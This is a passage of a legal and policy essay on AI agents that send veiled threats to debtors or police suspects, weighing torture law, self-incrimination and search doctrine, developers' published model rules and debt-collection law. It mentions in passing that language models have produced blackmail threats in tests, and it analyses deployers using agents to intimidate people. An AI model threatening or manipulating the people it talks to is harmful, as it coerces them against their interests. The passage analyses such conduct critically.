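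McAllister answers that the Convention has failed to restrain human interrogators, so nobody should rely on it to restrain machines. It has failed, but her protocol is open to the same objection, because a government that deliberately misreads the Convention could misread the protocol too.

Her argument is more convincing about an official who never considered the risk, because the reply based on intention doesn't apply to him and a rule based on foreseeable harm would. Such officials should be rare now that language models have produced blackmail threats in tests. There is also a case for reserving the word "torture" for people who meant to cause suffering or knowingly risked it, and punishing carelessness as a separate offence.

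Few veiled threats cause suffering severe enough to count as torture. But the Convention also requires states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment by officials that falls short of torture, and a threat alone can violate similar European rules. In 2002 a German police officer had a kidnapper threatened with severe pain unless he revealed where a missing boy was. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2010 that this was inhuman treatment, though not torture.

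### Silence and the body's answers

The American and Canadian constitutions both protect suspects from having to incriminate themselves. Thomasen bases her objection to the border kiosk's sensors partly on this protection. She argues roughly as follows:

1. The state can't force suspects to testify against themselves, although it can take physical evidence such as blood.
2. Evidence counts as testimony if it asserts a fact or discloses information, even without words. A nod can be testimony.
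3. Suppose a machine asks whether the murder weapon was a knife, a gun or a brick, and its sensors detect that the suspect recognises one of them. His reaction discloses what he knows.
4. A machine that reads such reactions in someone who has chosen to stay silent therefore forces him to testify.

Thomasen finds some support in *Schmerber v. California*, a 1966 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed police to take a suspect's blood without his consent. The court remarked that lie-detector tests might be different, because they measure the body to get what is essentially testimony. But the court didn't need to settle this to decide the case, and Thomasen admits that the remark may carry little weight today.

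The third step is the easiest to attack. Smoke reveals a fire without asserting anything, and a widening pupil may be more like smoke than like a nod. Thomasen relies on the legal scholar Dov Fox, who argues that a brain scan revealing what someone knows serves the same function as a statement. Their best point is that a suspect who gives blood still controls whether he shares his thoughts, but one whose reactions reveal the murder weapon doesn't.

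Thomasen also argues that reading these reactions is a search, which the state has to justify. The US and Canadian supreme courts have disagreed about similar technology. The US court held in 2001 that police conduct a search when they scan a home for heat. The Canadian court held in 2004 that they don't, because the heat revealed too little about what was happening inside. On sniffer dogs, the Canadian court has held that a sniff is a search. The US court has held that it isn't, because it reveals only whether contraband is present, but a machine that can ask about anything reveals far more.

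Courts treat a police dog's sniff as an act of the state, and Thomasen expects them to treat a robot interrogator the same way. Under American constitutional law, a confession is involuntary only if the police coerced it. If courts attribute a robot's threats to the police, a department can't defend a confession by arguing that software, rather than an officer, produced the threat.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

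Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic uses its constitution of January 2026 to train its Claude models. The constitution distinguishes operators, which build products on Claude, from users, who talk to it. Operators can restrict what Claude does but can't turn it against users. Whatever an operator says, Claude should not psychologically manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency, exploiting emotions or making threats. It also should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

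The constitution has less detail about outsiders. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. It should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. The constitution's general rules on honesty also forbid creating false impressions through true statements or misleading hints. These rules would cover the collection agency's remark about furniture removed from 400 homes.

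A debtor could be either a user or an outsider. If he texts directly with a Claude agent that the agency has set up, he is in the position of a user, even though he did not choose to be. If an employee of the agency asks Claude to write and send the messages, the debtor is an outsider. The veiled threat would break the rules in both cases, but the rule protecting users is more explicit.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under the December 2025 version, the model must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. This doesn't clearly cover the debtor, because the agenda is the agency's. OpenAI also makes a broad commitment in the document not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

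Much of the protection the Model Spec gives outsiders comes from its rules on privacy and on obeying the law. A model that follows the Model Spec should not send the veiled threat if debt-collection law forbids it, but it is less clear what the model should do for a lender that law doesn't cover. OpenAI's separate usage policies fill part of this gap by forbidding customers to use its services for threats, intimidation or harassment.

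Both companies have rules against intimidation, but Anthropic's constitution deals more directly with a deployer that wants to use the model against the person it is talking to. The constitution applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised model for a government could follow different rules.

### The same words in a police cell

Suppose a police force's agent sends the same two sentences to a suspect in custody who has refused to say where he was on Friday night. He answers and incriminates himself. The table compares his case with the debtor's, applying each rule as if it were in force where the man lives.

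| Rule | Debtor | Suspect |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on manipulation and exploitation | Probably not broken, for lack of significant harm | Possibly broken, especially if he confesses falsely and goes to prison |
| EU and state disclosure rules | Don't cover threats | Don't cover threats |
| EU consumer law | Possibly broken | Doesn't apply |
| US debt-collection law | Probably broken | Doesn't apply |
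| Convention against Torture | Doesn't apply to a private company acting alone | Probably not torture, but could be part of degrading treatment |
| US rule against coerced confessions | Doesn't apply | Broken if the threat overcame his will |
| Anthropic's constitution | Broken | Broken, if it covers the model |
| OpenAI's rules | Broken | Broken |

The law that most clearly forbids hinting at consequences applies only to debt collectors, even though the suspect has more to lose than the debtor. An American court might decide that one vague remark didn't make the suspect talk, and let the jury hear his answer.

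The developers' rules cover both men, but neither man can enforce them. Anthropic or OpenAI could end the agency's or the police force's access to its models if it learned of a violation. American law gives the debtor more recourse, because he can sue the agency for his losses and up to $1,000 in additional damages.
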